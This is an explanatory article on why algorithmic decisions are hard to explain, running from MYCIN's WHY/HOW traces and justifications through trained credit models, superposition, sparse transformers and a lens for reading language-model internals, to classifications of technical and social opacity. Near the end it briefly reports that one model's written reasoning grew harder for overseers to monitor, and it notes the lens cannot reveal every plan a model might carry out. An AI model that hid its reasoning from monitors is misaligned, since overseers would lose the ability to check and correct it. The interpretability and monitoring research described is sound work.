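# Making algorithmic decisions understandable: trained models, rule-based systems, and technical and social opacity

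## How written rules and trained models reach a decision

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computer programs to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that an official, doctor or loan officer confirms. Banks use such programs to grant or refuse credit, public offices to calculate benefits, and hospitals to support diagnosis. For decades, programmers usually built them by writing rules that specified what should follow from which facts, often with a specialist's help. Since the early 2010s, developers have increasingly relied on programs that derive their decision procedure from large collections of examples. These programs often predict better, but the people who run them find it harder to explain a result to the person affected, such as someone refused a loan.

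A rule-based system, the older kind of program, decides by applying if-then rules that people wrote. If the rules record a specialist's knowledge, it is an expert system. A trained model decides by a procedure that a computer fitted to example data and that no person wrote out. The organisation that uses either kind of program is its deployer, and the person the program decides about is the affected person. What a deployer can tell an affected person depends first on how the program gets from the facts to the decision.

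### Facts, rules and the inference engine

A rule-based system has a store of facts about the case at hand, a set of rules, and an inference engine, which is the general-purpose program that applies the rules to the facts. The engine contains nothing about medicine or welfare law. All of that sits in the rules. Suppose, as an invented example, that a council awards heating grants by three of them:

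- Rule 1: if the household has a low income and includes a vulnerable person, then it qualifies for the grant.
- Rule 2: if monthly income per head is below 900 euros, then the household has a low income.
- Rule 3: if any member is under 5 or over 75, then the household includes a vulnerable person.

An engine can start from the facts and apply every rule that fits them until nothing new follows (forward chaining), or start from a conclusion and work back to the facts it needs (backward chaining). In a backward-chaining example, the engine takes "qualifies for the grant" as its goal. Only rule 1 has that conclusion, so its two conditions, low income and a vulnerable person in the household, become the next goals. Rule 2 determines low income from income per head. No rule yields that figure, so the program prompts the clerk, who enters 740, and rule 2 applies. The engine then uses rule 3 to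 check for a vulnerable person and prompts for the ages of the household members, which are 74 and 71. Rule 3 fails and no other rule could establish that condition, so the household gets no grant.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* reduces the procedure to a function of a few lines. A goal holds if it is already among the facts. If it is not, the function looks for a rule that concludes the goal and tries to prove each of the rule's conditions in the same way. The program asks the user only when no rule concludes the goal. This spares the clerk questions that don't matter to the case. If the income had been 1,200 euros, for example, the engine could have stopped before checking anyone's age.

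MYCIN, an expert system that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, worked backwards in this way on a larger scale. *Details of the Consultation System* records that the original version had 200 rules, each with a premise (the if-part) and an action (the then-part). Scott, Clancey and colleagues print one of them in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. If an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test) and has the round shape of a coccus, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the genus *Neisseria*. The .8 is a certainty factor, which measures how far to believe the conclusion if the premise were definitely true. Unlike the heating-grant program, which stopped at the first rule to succeed, MYCIN tried every rule relevant to a question and combined the results. In one consultation, three successive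 rules brought the certainty that an organism was *E. coli* to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74.

### Asking why and how

A physician could interrupt a MYCIN consultation by typing WHY or HOW. In a session that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the physician types WHY at the fifteenth question, which asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The program first prints its interpretation of WHY (why does it matter where the patient caught the infection?). Then it prints its current goal, to find the category of the organism, and the rule it is trying to apply. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative, is rod-shaped, and can grow with or without oxygen. If the infection did not come from the hospital, the rule gives strong evidence, again 0.8, that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moves up one level, to the rule that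 uses the category to identify the organism.

HOW works in the opposite direction, tracing a conclusion down to its evidence. When the physician asks how the program settled the point about oxygen, it prints the number of the rule it used and the certainty that the rule gave the conclusion. When the physician asks the same about the dye test, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question. Many wrong decisions start from a wrong entry, and a record that separates what the program inferred from what somebody typed makes that entry easier to find.

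The WHY and HOW commands both use what Scott and colleagues call the history tree. Each node is a goal and records whether the program pursued it by asking a question or by applying rules. For each rule, the node also records whether the rule succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. WHY moves up the tree and HOW moves down it. The program can also use the tree to answer questions about things that did not happen. In another exchange, a user asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. The answer is that only one rule could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that rule required a round organism, whereas this one was a rod. The heating-grant program could similarly explain to the household it turned down that rule 3 failed because neither 74 nor 71 is over 75.

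MYCIN's developers composed all its rules from a library of 60 basic elements and gave each element an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a sentence without anyone writing explanations by hand. Because the sentence comes from the same rule that the engine executed, it always matches that rule. Post-hoc explanations of trained models come from a separate method applied after training, so they are not guaranteed to match what the model computed.

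### What the record leaves out

The MYCIN group discovered the limits of this facility when they tried to teach with it. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, Clancey describes GUIDON, a program that presented MYCIN's rules to medical students. He was surprised by how little the explanations helped them. His best-known example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." A student who asked why the patient's age mattered would only be shown this rule again. MYCIN did not contain the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, a change that doctors and patients want to avoid. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in 1975 about his difficulty with this rule, though he remembers the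 age limit as 7. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or gave a reason so slowly and tentatively that they had clearly not been using it. They had not been careless, because the steps between the child's age and the choice of drug are the same in every case and a practitioner does not need to go through them again. A program that only has to reach the right answer does not need them either, and MYCIN performed well without them.

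The reasons behind a rule begin to matter when a case is unusual. A doctor who knows that the rule against giving children tetracycline protects their teeth also knows to break it when the infection may kill the child. Clancey adds the case of a fungal meningitis that appeared unexpectedly in the San Francisco Bay Area. Patients normally caught it by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but this time freak winds had carried the organism to them. A human expert can explain these infections from knowledge of how the disease spreads, which is missing from a program that holds only the association between travel and infection.

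Other omissions are harder to see. One MYCIN rule links alcoholism to certain kinds of bacterial meningitis, but only for patients older than 17. The age condition keeps the program from asking a child about drinking and is not medical evidence. It rests on the social assumption that minors are not alcoholics, which Clancey notes is not true by definition and should have its own certainty factor. The rule therefore never applies to a sixteen-year-old who drinks heavily, and a printout of the failed condition does not show why the condition is there. Certainty factors in rules about causes usually combine an estimate of probability with a judgement of how serious it would be to overlook the diagnosis, so it is a mistake to read 0.4 as a frequency. MYCIN also tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which its developers had entered them, so a student would often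 have been wrong to assume a clinical reason for the order of its questions.

A trace describes the steps by which a program reached its output, while a justification explains why those steps are right for the purpose. *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) makes this distinction for explanation programs in general. Translating the code, or a log of its execution, into English can show what a program did, but not why that was reasonable, unless somebody has written the reason in beforehand as ready-made text. In the heating-grant case, the trace is that 74 is not over 75. The justification for setting the threshold at 75, if it exists anywhere, is in the council's papers. It may be a finding about cold and mortality, a budget ceiling, or a number copied from another scheme.

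Developers can add justifications to rules afterwards, but the work is slow and has no natural stopping point. Clancey wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a general story of infection: an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies there and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that drinking lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. A fuller reworking of the rule base, called NEOMYCIN, took many hours with the original authors to recover the purpose of each condition. Justifications can also continue indefinitely, and the one for the tetracycline rule leads within a few steps to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argues that an explanation is satisfactory once it reaches something the listener already understands, such as why a patient would not want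 black teeth.

Ten years later, in his notes of 1993, Clancey treats a justification as a record of design choices, open to revision as circumstances change, and no longer as an objective statement of why a rule is true. He also holds that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on the practices of the people who use it. That seems right for the heating grant as well. The three rules are transparent to a clerk who works with them daily, but possibly not to a pensioner who has never heard of "income per head".

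### Fitting a model to examples

A trained model comes about differently. Take another invented case, a lender with records of past borrowers. For each borrower the records hold two features, a feature being one input that a model uses: monthly income in thousands of euros (x₁) and the number of missed payments (x₂). They also hold the label, the known outcome, which here is whether the borrower repaid. The developer chooses a general form for the model, for instance a weighted sum:

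score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

If the score is above zero, the output is "lend". The numbers w₁, w₂ and b are the model's parameters. They start at arbitrary values, say 0.5, −1 and −0.5, and the training procedure, rather than the developer, sets their final values. A borrower with an income of 3 and two missed payments scores 1.5 − 2 − 0.5 = −1, so the model would have refused her, but the records show that she repaid. The training procedure therefore shifts each parameter a little in the direction that raises her score. One simple scheme adds a tenth of each feature's value to that feature's weight, and 0.1 to b. The parameters become 0.8, −0.8 and −0.4, her score becomes 2.4 − 1.6 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the output is now "lend". The procedure runs through all the records, usually many times, with each correction partly undoing others, until the errors stop falling. The developer then tests the model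 on records not used in training, since a model can fit its training examples closely and still fail on new ones.

The finished model's decisions can be traced as exactly as MYCIN's. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and compares the total with zero. But no person chose the weights. If the weight on missed payments ends up at −0.8, it is because the model made few errors on these particular borrowers with that value, not because a credit officer decided that a missed payment should count for that much. With only two features, both plainly named, a person can still look at the weights and ask whether they make sense.

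*Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), an article for the French data protection authority (CNIL), uses pictures of animals to show what happens when the named features are also removed. Its first example is a classifier made largely by hand. The developer knows that giraffes have longer necks than cats, and writes a program that measures how much of the animal's body the neck takes up. In a set of labelled example pictures, the neck exceeds 30% of the body for 97% of the giraffes and 5% of the cats. The developer therefore writes a rule that classifies an animal as a giraffe if its neck exceeds 30% of its body, and as a cat otherwise. On new pictures the rule is right 93% of the time. These figures are illustrative but consistent. The rule must be right between 95% and 97% of the time on the example pictures, whatever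 the mix of animals, but it can be less accurate on new pictures, which is why it is tested on them.

A person had the idea that necks matter, and data helped set the threshold in this rule. The justification therefore exists before the program does. The program's failures can also be understood. If it mistakes a giraffe for a cat, we can check whether the giraffe was lying with its neck folded or the photographer had left its neck out of the frame.

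### A network without a theory of its objects

Image recognition programs used more elaborate versions of this approach until 2012. They were tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in an annual competition to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. According to Berkouk and colleagues, the 2011 winners used a hand-designed technique to extract patterns that stay the same when an object is larger or elsewhere in the frame, then fitted a statistical classifier to those patterns. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple units that each compute a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper) reports that the network had 60 million parameters and 650,000 units. The correct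 label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

The team scaled and cropped each picture to a standard size and subtracted the average brightness at each point, but otherwise left the colour values of the pixels unchanged. Training on about 1.2 million labelled pictures took five to six days on two graphics processors. During training, the program formed the features it used, as settings of its parameters, without being given any description of necks, fur or ears.

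The developers did contribute some knowledge. Krizhevsky and colleagues point out that the structure of this type of network builds in assumptions about images, chiefly that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern useful in one part of a picture is useful in another. They also trained the network on mirrored copies of the pictures, which assumes that a mirrored husky is still a husky. These assumptions concern photographs in general and include nothing specific to huskies. Some design choices were based on experiments. Removing any one of the network's five convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns, made the results worse, although each held no more than 1% of the parameters. The team took this as a sign that depth mattered, but the result does not explain what each layer does.

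The reprint opens by recounting that, a few years earlier, a leading conference had rejected a neural-network paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The reviewers were wrong about where performance would come from, but they had a point about insight. Krizhevsky and colleagues conclude that, with enough data and computation, learning beats programming for complicated tasks that combine many noisy cues. Their conclusion concerns results on such tasks and leaves open whether anyone understands the program that achieves them.

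Anyone with the 2012 network's parameters can print a trace of its computation, which consists of many millions of multiplications and additions. Berkouk and colleagues explain the term "black box" in this way: one can describe the whole computation as elementary arithmetic, but the sequence has no direct relation to any idea in the developers' heads. MYCIN also lacked its justifications, but Clancey could collect them from medical knowledge. Nobody wrote the network's procedure, so there is no author to ask why it takes a given step. Having an author does not guarantee an explanation, however, and some administrations can no longer explain even their rule-based benefit calculations, for organisational reasons.

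### Who wants an explanation, and for what

The demand for explanations predates the widespread use of neural networks and has always come from different kinds of people. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) argued that a medical advice program must be able to adapt its explanations to its users' varying needs. Traces and justifications do not meet those needs equally well.

Developers want to find faults and to change a system without breaking it. They can use a trace to find the rule or input behind a wrong output. It is harder to judge whether a proposed change is an improvement, because they need to know what the rule was for. Clancey gives the example of a MYCIN rule that turned protein levels in the spinal fluid into a table of certainty factors for four types of infection. A physician new to the system could hardly alter the table without first learning why it was correct.

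Domain experts, such as doctors, have to decide whether to follow a program's advice. Darlington (2008) cites a study of physicians' expectations in which explanation was the most important requirement for such programs. Scott and colleagues also expected experts to accept a system more readily if it could explain itself. However, acceptance is a doubtful measure of an explanation, because a false explanation can satisfy people and even improve their work. Clancey mentions that medical students long learned to connect low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biological research has discredited that account, but it still helps students remember the rule.

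Managers are responsible for what they delegate to a program. According to Berkouk and colleagues, an organisation that lets a system act, or lets its staff act on the system's results, must either show that it has the system under control or be able to justify those results. Managers need to know what the system relies on in general, where it fails, and who can correct it, but they rarely need the trace of a single case. Regulators outside the organisation need much the same information to judge the system against the law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sorts systems by risk and puts strict obligations on high-risk ones, which include software for recruitment and border control. To check compliance, an authority needs documents and test results that cover many decisions.

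The affected person has one decision to deal with, and usually no training in the field or in computing. Berkouk and colleagues describe the explanations that European and French law offers this person. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to provide useful information about the logic involved in certain cases of automated decision-making. French law goes further for administrative decisions about individuals, requiring the authority to be able to explain "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it applied the processing to the person concerned. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's part in a decision and of the decision's main elements, where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

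These provisions require more than a trace of the steps, though how much more is debatable. The 74-year-old who was refused a heating grant can use the trace to check whether the clerk entered her age and income correctly. If both are correct but she thinks the age limit of 75 is unfair, the trace no longer helps her, and she needs to know the council's reason for the limit before she can dispute it.

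## Why models that predict better are often harder to interpret

A lender's staff can understand a trained model that uses two plainly named features. If the model uses hundreds of features, or features it learned during training, even its developers may be unable to explain in human terms why an applicant received her score. This is technical opacity, which comes from the model itself and not from the organisation around it.

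Deployers tolerate opacity because opaque models often predict better. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 249 methods for moving readable rules into or out of trained models. It starts from an inverse relation between interpretability and predictive performance that several experts have observed in practice. No theorem establishes this relation, but it has causes, and all, some or none of them may apply to a given task.

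### Features that depend on one another

Suppose, again as an invented example, that a lender knows two things about its past borrowers: whether they moved house in the year before the loan, and whether they changed jobs. The four possible groups are equally large and repaid at these rates:

| | Same job | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Same address | 90% | 70% |
| New address | 70% | 90% |

Perhaps people who move for a new job repay as reliably as people who do neither, while making only one of these changes is more often a sign of trouble. A weighted sum of the two features cannot express this. Borrowers who moved repaid at 80% on average, as did borrowers who did not move, and the same holds for changing jobs. A model that gives each feature one fixed weight therefore gives both a weight of zero and predicts 80% for everyone. If the lender needs 85% to cover its losses, it will lend to nobody.

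A third term, the product of the two features, solves the problem. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the formula is:

repayment rate = 0.9 − 0.2 × moved − 0.2 × new job + 0.4 × (moved × new job)

Now the lender can pick out the half of its applicants who repay at 90%. But the effect of moving house on the prediction now depends on whether the applicant also changed jobs, which statisticians call an interaction. Moving lowers the prediction by 0.2 for people who kept their job and raises it by 0.2 for people who changed it, so the weight of −0.2 beside "moved" is correct only for people who kept their job.

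The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of features. Twenty yes-or-no features form 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2) and 1,140 triples (20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6). Their values can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, and the effect of one feature, such as moving house, could in principle differ across all 524,288 combinations of the other nineteen. A lender with records of 100,000 borrowers has no example of at least nine in ten of the full combinations. The model's predictions for those combinations depend on how its mathematical form extends the patterns in the records, and two models that fit the records equally well can make different predictions for the same new applicant.

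Decision trees show how models become harder to read as they capture more interactions between features. A decision tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests to the features, and each path through the tests ends in a prediction. A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 paths with up to four conditions each, so a loan officer can read the whole model on one page, but no path can combine more than four features. To capture more interactions, developers often add up the outputs of many trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A model with 500 trees of depth 6 has up to 500 × 64 = 32,000 paths.

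An applicant follows only one path through each tree, but that still makes 500 paths and up to 3,000 conditions. The same feature appears repeatedly with different thresholds, and a higher income may raise the score in one tree and lower it in the next. The lender could print an exact trace of these steps, but the applicant could not use it.

A single tree can also be hard to read. At depth 15, it can have 32,768 end points, slightly more than the 500 small trees together. Ciatto and colleagues likewise point out that trees and linear models, which textbooks usually class as interpretable, grow and become harder for people to read as the data gain more dimensions.

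### Many weak signals

Accuracy can also come from many features that each contribute very little. Suppose that each of a lender's features predicts the right answer 55% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote of 11 features is right about 63% of the time, a vote of 101 about 84%, and a vote of 401 about 98%. The gain is smaller in practice because real features overlap (income, postcode and type of phone all partly reflect the same circumstances), but it is often large enough that developers hesitate to remove weak ones.

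A person can take in perhaps ten reasons from an explanation. Cutting the model from 101 signals to 11 would lower its accuracy from 84% to 63%, so a short explanation omits most of what makes the full model accurate. If 54 signals favour refusing a loan and 47 favour granting it, removing any six of the 54 would not change the refusal. An applicant who asks why they were refused could therefore be given 54 reasons, none of which was decisive on its own.

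In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) uses a spam filter to explain the opacity that she attributes to machine learning itself, rather than to secrecy or a lack of technical training. The filter splits each email into words and ignores their order. Training gives each word in the vocabulary a weight for how strongly it indicates spam. To classify a new email, the filter adds up the weights of its words and compares the total with a threshold.

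People recognise spam by genre, such as the letter from a stranger who needs help moving a fortune abroad, or the sales pitch for cheap pills. A spam filter that adds up word scores contains no representation of either genre. Its total may depend on dozens of everyday words that have nothing to do with fraud but occur somewhat more often in spam than in other mail.

Nobody is hiding anything in this example, and the arithmetic is just addition, but the model is still hard to interpret. Burrell attributes the difficulty to a mismatch between the training procedure, which optimises over thousands of dimensions, one for every word, and people, who reason with a few categories that mean something to them. Even if the code is clear and the emails are easy to read, opacity still arises when the code processes the emails. She considers listing the ten words with the most weight in an email, but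 warns that this gives an incomplete understanding at best and false reassurance at worst. The voting example supports her warning when the weight is spread thinly across many words, but if two words carry most of the total, a list of ten is a fair account.

Her filter is also easier to interpret than a neural network. Each word has the same weight in every email, so the filter's developer can say exactly how deleting a word would change the total. In a neural network, words interact, so the effect of deleting one depends on the others, and the developer can't read it from a single weight.

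### Features that take shape during training

Each number in the spam filter has a plain name, because it belongs to a word. Ciatto and colleagues call this a local representation. Neural networks mostly use distributed representations, in which a single number means almost nothing apart from its neighbours. A toy example shows how that can work, and why it pays. Suppose a network has to keep three things apart in photographs but has only two units to do it with. Training might settle on these pairs of values:

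- husky: (1, 0)
- wolf: (−0.5, 0.87)
- snow: (−0.5, −0.87)

To test for a wolf, a later unit multiplies the two incoming values by −0.5 and 0.87 and adds the results. A wolf gives about 1, while a husky and snow each give about −0.5, so a positive total means a wolf. The same method works for huskies and snow. It also works for a wolf in the snow, where the pairs add up to (−1, 0) and both tests come out positive. It fails only when all three occur together and the pairs cancel out. The network has fitted three concepts into two units with few errors, but neither unit stands for wolves alone or snow alone, so a person who finds −0.5 in the first unit cannot tell which of them is present.

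Researchers call this packing superposition. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe it as one suspected reason that language models are hard to interpret. Under this hypothesis, an ordinary network approximates a much larger one whose parts would be untangled. If that is right, the packing that makes a network hard to interpret also accounts for part of the accuracy it achieves at a given size.

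Printing every parameter of a model does not explain it. The 2012 image network had 60 million parameters, and reading one per second, day and night, would take almost two years. The bigger problem is that the size of a single weight has no meaning by itself. In a common type of network, each unit passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If we double all the parameters that feed into such a unit and halve all the weights that lead out of it, every parameter attached to the unit changes, but the network's outputs stay exactly the same.

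A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. The same weight can also belong to many circuits and contribute something different to each. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that in language models trained with most weights forced to zero, a substantial share of the remaining weights could be explained individually, a much larger share than in ordinary models.

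### Models that people can follow but not make sense of

The models discussed so far are hard to follow because they are large and entangled. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Selbst and Barocas call such models inscrutable. They distinguish them from non-intuitive models, which people can follow easily but without finding a sensible account of why the relationships in them should hold.

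Suppose a lender's decision tree has three rules, and one of them refuses applicants who filled in the form on a phone with less than 20% battery. Anyone can follow this rule, but simplifying it further wouldn't explain what a phone's battery has to do with repaying a loan. The correlation may be an accident of one year's records. It may also reflect long shifts away from a socket, or unstable housing, in which case the battery level is a proxy for something the lender might not be allowed to use. The tetracycline rule in MYCIN looked just as arbitrary to a student, but there was a medical reason for it that Clancey could look up. There may be no recorded reason for the battery rule, and someone would have to investigate the borrowers and the data to find one.

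Conversely, a model of 500 trees that uses only income, debts and missed payments is inscrutable, even though each input makes sense. A simpler form or a good summary might help people understand that model. Neither would help with the battery rule, which is already easy to follow but lacks a justification.

A developer could use only features with an obvious connection to the outcome, but this would make the model less accurate where the strange correlations are real. It also would not reliably exclude false relationships, since an intuitive explanation can be wrong, as with the claim that bacteria eat the glucose in the spinal fluid. Still, an affected person has good reason to distrust a relationship that nobody can explain. It may stop holding without warning when circumstances change, and nobody can tell whether it is fair until someone explains it.

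### Trading capability for readability in a sparse network

When these causes are absent, an opaque model predicts no better than an interpretable one. If moving house lowered repayment by the same amount for everybody, the product term in the lender's formula would be zero and a weighted sum would be just as accurate. If three features held nearly all the information, another hundred would mostly add noise. Ciatto and colleagues also point to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm outperforms the others on every possible task. The link between performance and opacity is therefore only a tendency, and developers have to measure its strength for each task.

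Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the trade-off between capability and interpretability in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each unit then had few connections, which left little room to spread a concept over many units. They measured capability by how well a model predicted the next token (a word, symbol or piece of one).

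Interpretability is harder to measure. The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an automatic procedure froze as many of the model's units as it could at their average values, so that they no longer responded to the input, while keeping the error below a fixed limit. The remaining connections formed a circuit, and the fewer it had, the more interpretable the model was judged to be. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of equal capability. The models could still do a task with everything outside its circuit frozen, but their performance dropped severely when only the circuit was frozen.

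The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections, so it can be described in words. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second unit's signal to the end of the text, where it determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

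A second circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding code, and a high average indicates a nested list. The team predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to make errors. Very long lists did cause errors, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar capability. Developers would want this kind of explanation because it helps them identify failures before they occur in use.

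When the total number of parameters was held constant, models with more weights set to zero were easier to interpret but worse at prediction. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improved both. The trade-off between capability and interpretability is therefore not fixed, and a deployer can gain some of both by using a bigger model.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable capability, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They consider it infeasible to build a leading model this way or to interpret one fully with their method. A circuit's small size is also only a proxy for whether people can understand it. The researchers worked through three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about a day's work. On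 harder tasks, concepts were still spread across several units. The researchers leave open the possibility that more capable models do complex things in ways that no simple description fits.

### What researchers can read in a large language model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from finished commercial models, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tried to read what they could. A language model holds a long list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Only after the last layer does it convert the list into a score for every word it might produce next. The team's method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words the list at an earlier layer makes more likely, either at once or later in the text. In simplified form:

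word scores = U × J × h

Here h is the list of numbers at the layer in question, and U is the model's own table for converting its final list of numbers into word scores. J records how a small change in h would alter that final list, averaged over many positions in 1,000 sample texts. Averaging removes the peculiarities of individual texts and keeps the information about which words h generally makes the model more likely to produce. The calculation gives a ranked list of words for each token and layer.

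In one test, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Because this alone did not prove that the model used the word, the researchers swapped the component for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the other numbers unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required a similar unspoken step, swaps produced the matching answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible word list, although many of the swaps failed.

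Only about 25 of these readable word components are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal numbers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens returns mostly noise, and the researchers do not know whether such components are absent there or the method misses them. The components can still be important despite their small share of the variation. When the team removed the ten strongest at each token across a broad band of layers, accuracy on questions that require an unstated step fell to nearly zero.

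*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that with the components removed, the model still wrote fluently, classified the sentiment of texts, answered multiple-choice questions and pulled facts out of passages about as well as before. In another experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the readable part while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French, but when told to continue the passage, it did so in correct Spanish. Both tasks used information about the language, but only naming it relied on the part that the lens can show.

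This division is awkward for a deployer because sorting letters or applications into categories resembles the tasks the model could still do after the removal more than those it could not. The deployer might therefore learn little from the lens's word list about how the model sorted a particular application. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict whether a given task will depend on the readable part.

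The lists are also incomplete. The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection", a hidden instruction planted in a text, appears as two separate entries. It does not show how concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any indicated connection. At some points, the researchers cannot make sense of the top words. They recommend the lens as one tool for checking models but do not claim that it would reveal every plan a model might carry out.

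A language model's written reasoning, the steps it writes before its answer, is easier to access. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the readable components reduced Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps. They interpret this to mean that writing out the steps replaces work the model would otherwise have to do internally. How much an overseer can learn from such text may change from one model to the next. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

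## Telling technical opacity from social opacity

A loan applicant who asks why she was refused and gets no reasons usually cannot tell why the lender gave none. The lender's model may be so complex that its own developers cannot explain its logic. The lender may know the logic but keep it secret, or the clerk who answers her letter may never have learned it. Each of these causes needs a different remedy. Using a sparser network does not help if the lender keeps the model secret, and a court order to disclose the parameters achieves little if nobody can interpret them.

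### Opaque to whom

Whether a process is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its elements that are relevant to knowledge. Durán and Formanek, whom Müller also quotes, restated this in 2018 in terms of justification, so that a process is opaque to someone who can neither access nor survey all the steps of its justification.

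Both definitions include a person and a time, and these details matter in practice. For example, the heating-grant rules may become opaque to the council once the clerk who applies them retires and nobody else remembers what each rule was for.

The definitions classify MYCIN's tetracycline rule differently. A student could follow every step, but the process was still opaque to him in Durán and Formanek's sense because he didn't know the reason for the rule. Their definition is closer to what most affected people want. Müller observes that someone who asks "why?" after a bank rejects a credit card application wants reasons that justify the decision, and a list of causes is not enough. How full the justification must be depends on the stakes. Courts and safety-critical work require far more than everyday life does, and people are often poor at explaining their own decisions.

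### How the main classifications fit together

Burrell's article on spam filters distinguishes three forms of opacity. Companies and governments keep some programs secret, and most people lack the training to read code. The third form comes from machine learning, which optimises over thousands of dimensions in a way that doesn't match how humans reason.

Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, sorts opaque systems by what the law can do about them. He opens with the case of Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin police arrested in 2013 after a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part in it and pleaded guilty to lesser charges. Before sentencing, the court ordered a risk assessment with COMPAS, a program that rates from one to ten how likely a defendant is to commit further crimes. The judge cited the result in justifying a six-year prison sentence. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could examine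 how COMPAS produced the scores, because its maker treats the formula as a trade secret.

Chesterman calls this proprietary opacity, and a court can lift it by ordering disclosure. Complex opacity affects systems that only specialists can understand, often because many people have added to them over the years. Courts already deal with such matters by calling experts. Neither court orders nor experts can remove natural opacity, which he finds in some deep-learning systems. Society then has to find new kinds of explanation, accept some decisions without an explanation, or keep machines out of those decisions.

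Researchers in information systems distinguish technical from social opacity differently. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues, 2025) uses terms from a 2021 article by Berente and colleagues. In that article, explainability is the technical side, defined as "an algorithm's ability to be codified and understood at least by some party". Interpretability is the social side, a particular person's ability to make sense of what the system is doing. Transparency is how much the organisation chooses to disclose.

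This vocabulary conflicts with the usual technical one, in which a model is interpretable if its form is simple enough for a person to follow. In Berente and colleagues' terms, a short decision tree is explainable but may not be interpretable to a pensioner who has never seen one. When a supplier claims that its model is "interpretable", readers should therefore find out which sense the supplier means.

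Müller classifies opacity by who lacks an explanation. In shallow opacity, only the affected person lacks one, as when a bank tells a customer that "the system has decided", although the bank could find the reasons if it wanted to. In standard opacity, the experts cannot explain the output either. His third kind, deep opacity, concerns what people might one day learn from a body of data and has no counterpart in the other schemes.

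| Obstacle | Burrell | Chesterman | Berente and colleagues | Müller | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone withholds the logic | Secrecy | Proprietary | Lack of transparency | Shallow | Social opacity |
| The person cannot follow the explanation | Technical illiteracy | Complex | Lack of interpretability | No separate term | Social opacity |
| The organisation has lost track of its own system | No separate term | Complex | No separate term | No separate term | Social opacity |
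| Not even the developers can state the logic in human terms | Mismatch | Natural | Lack of explainability | Standard | Technical opacity |

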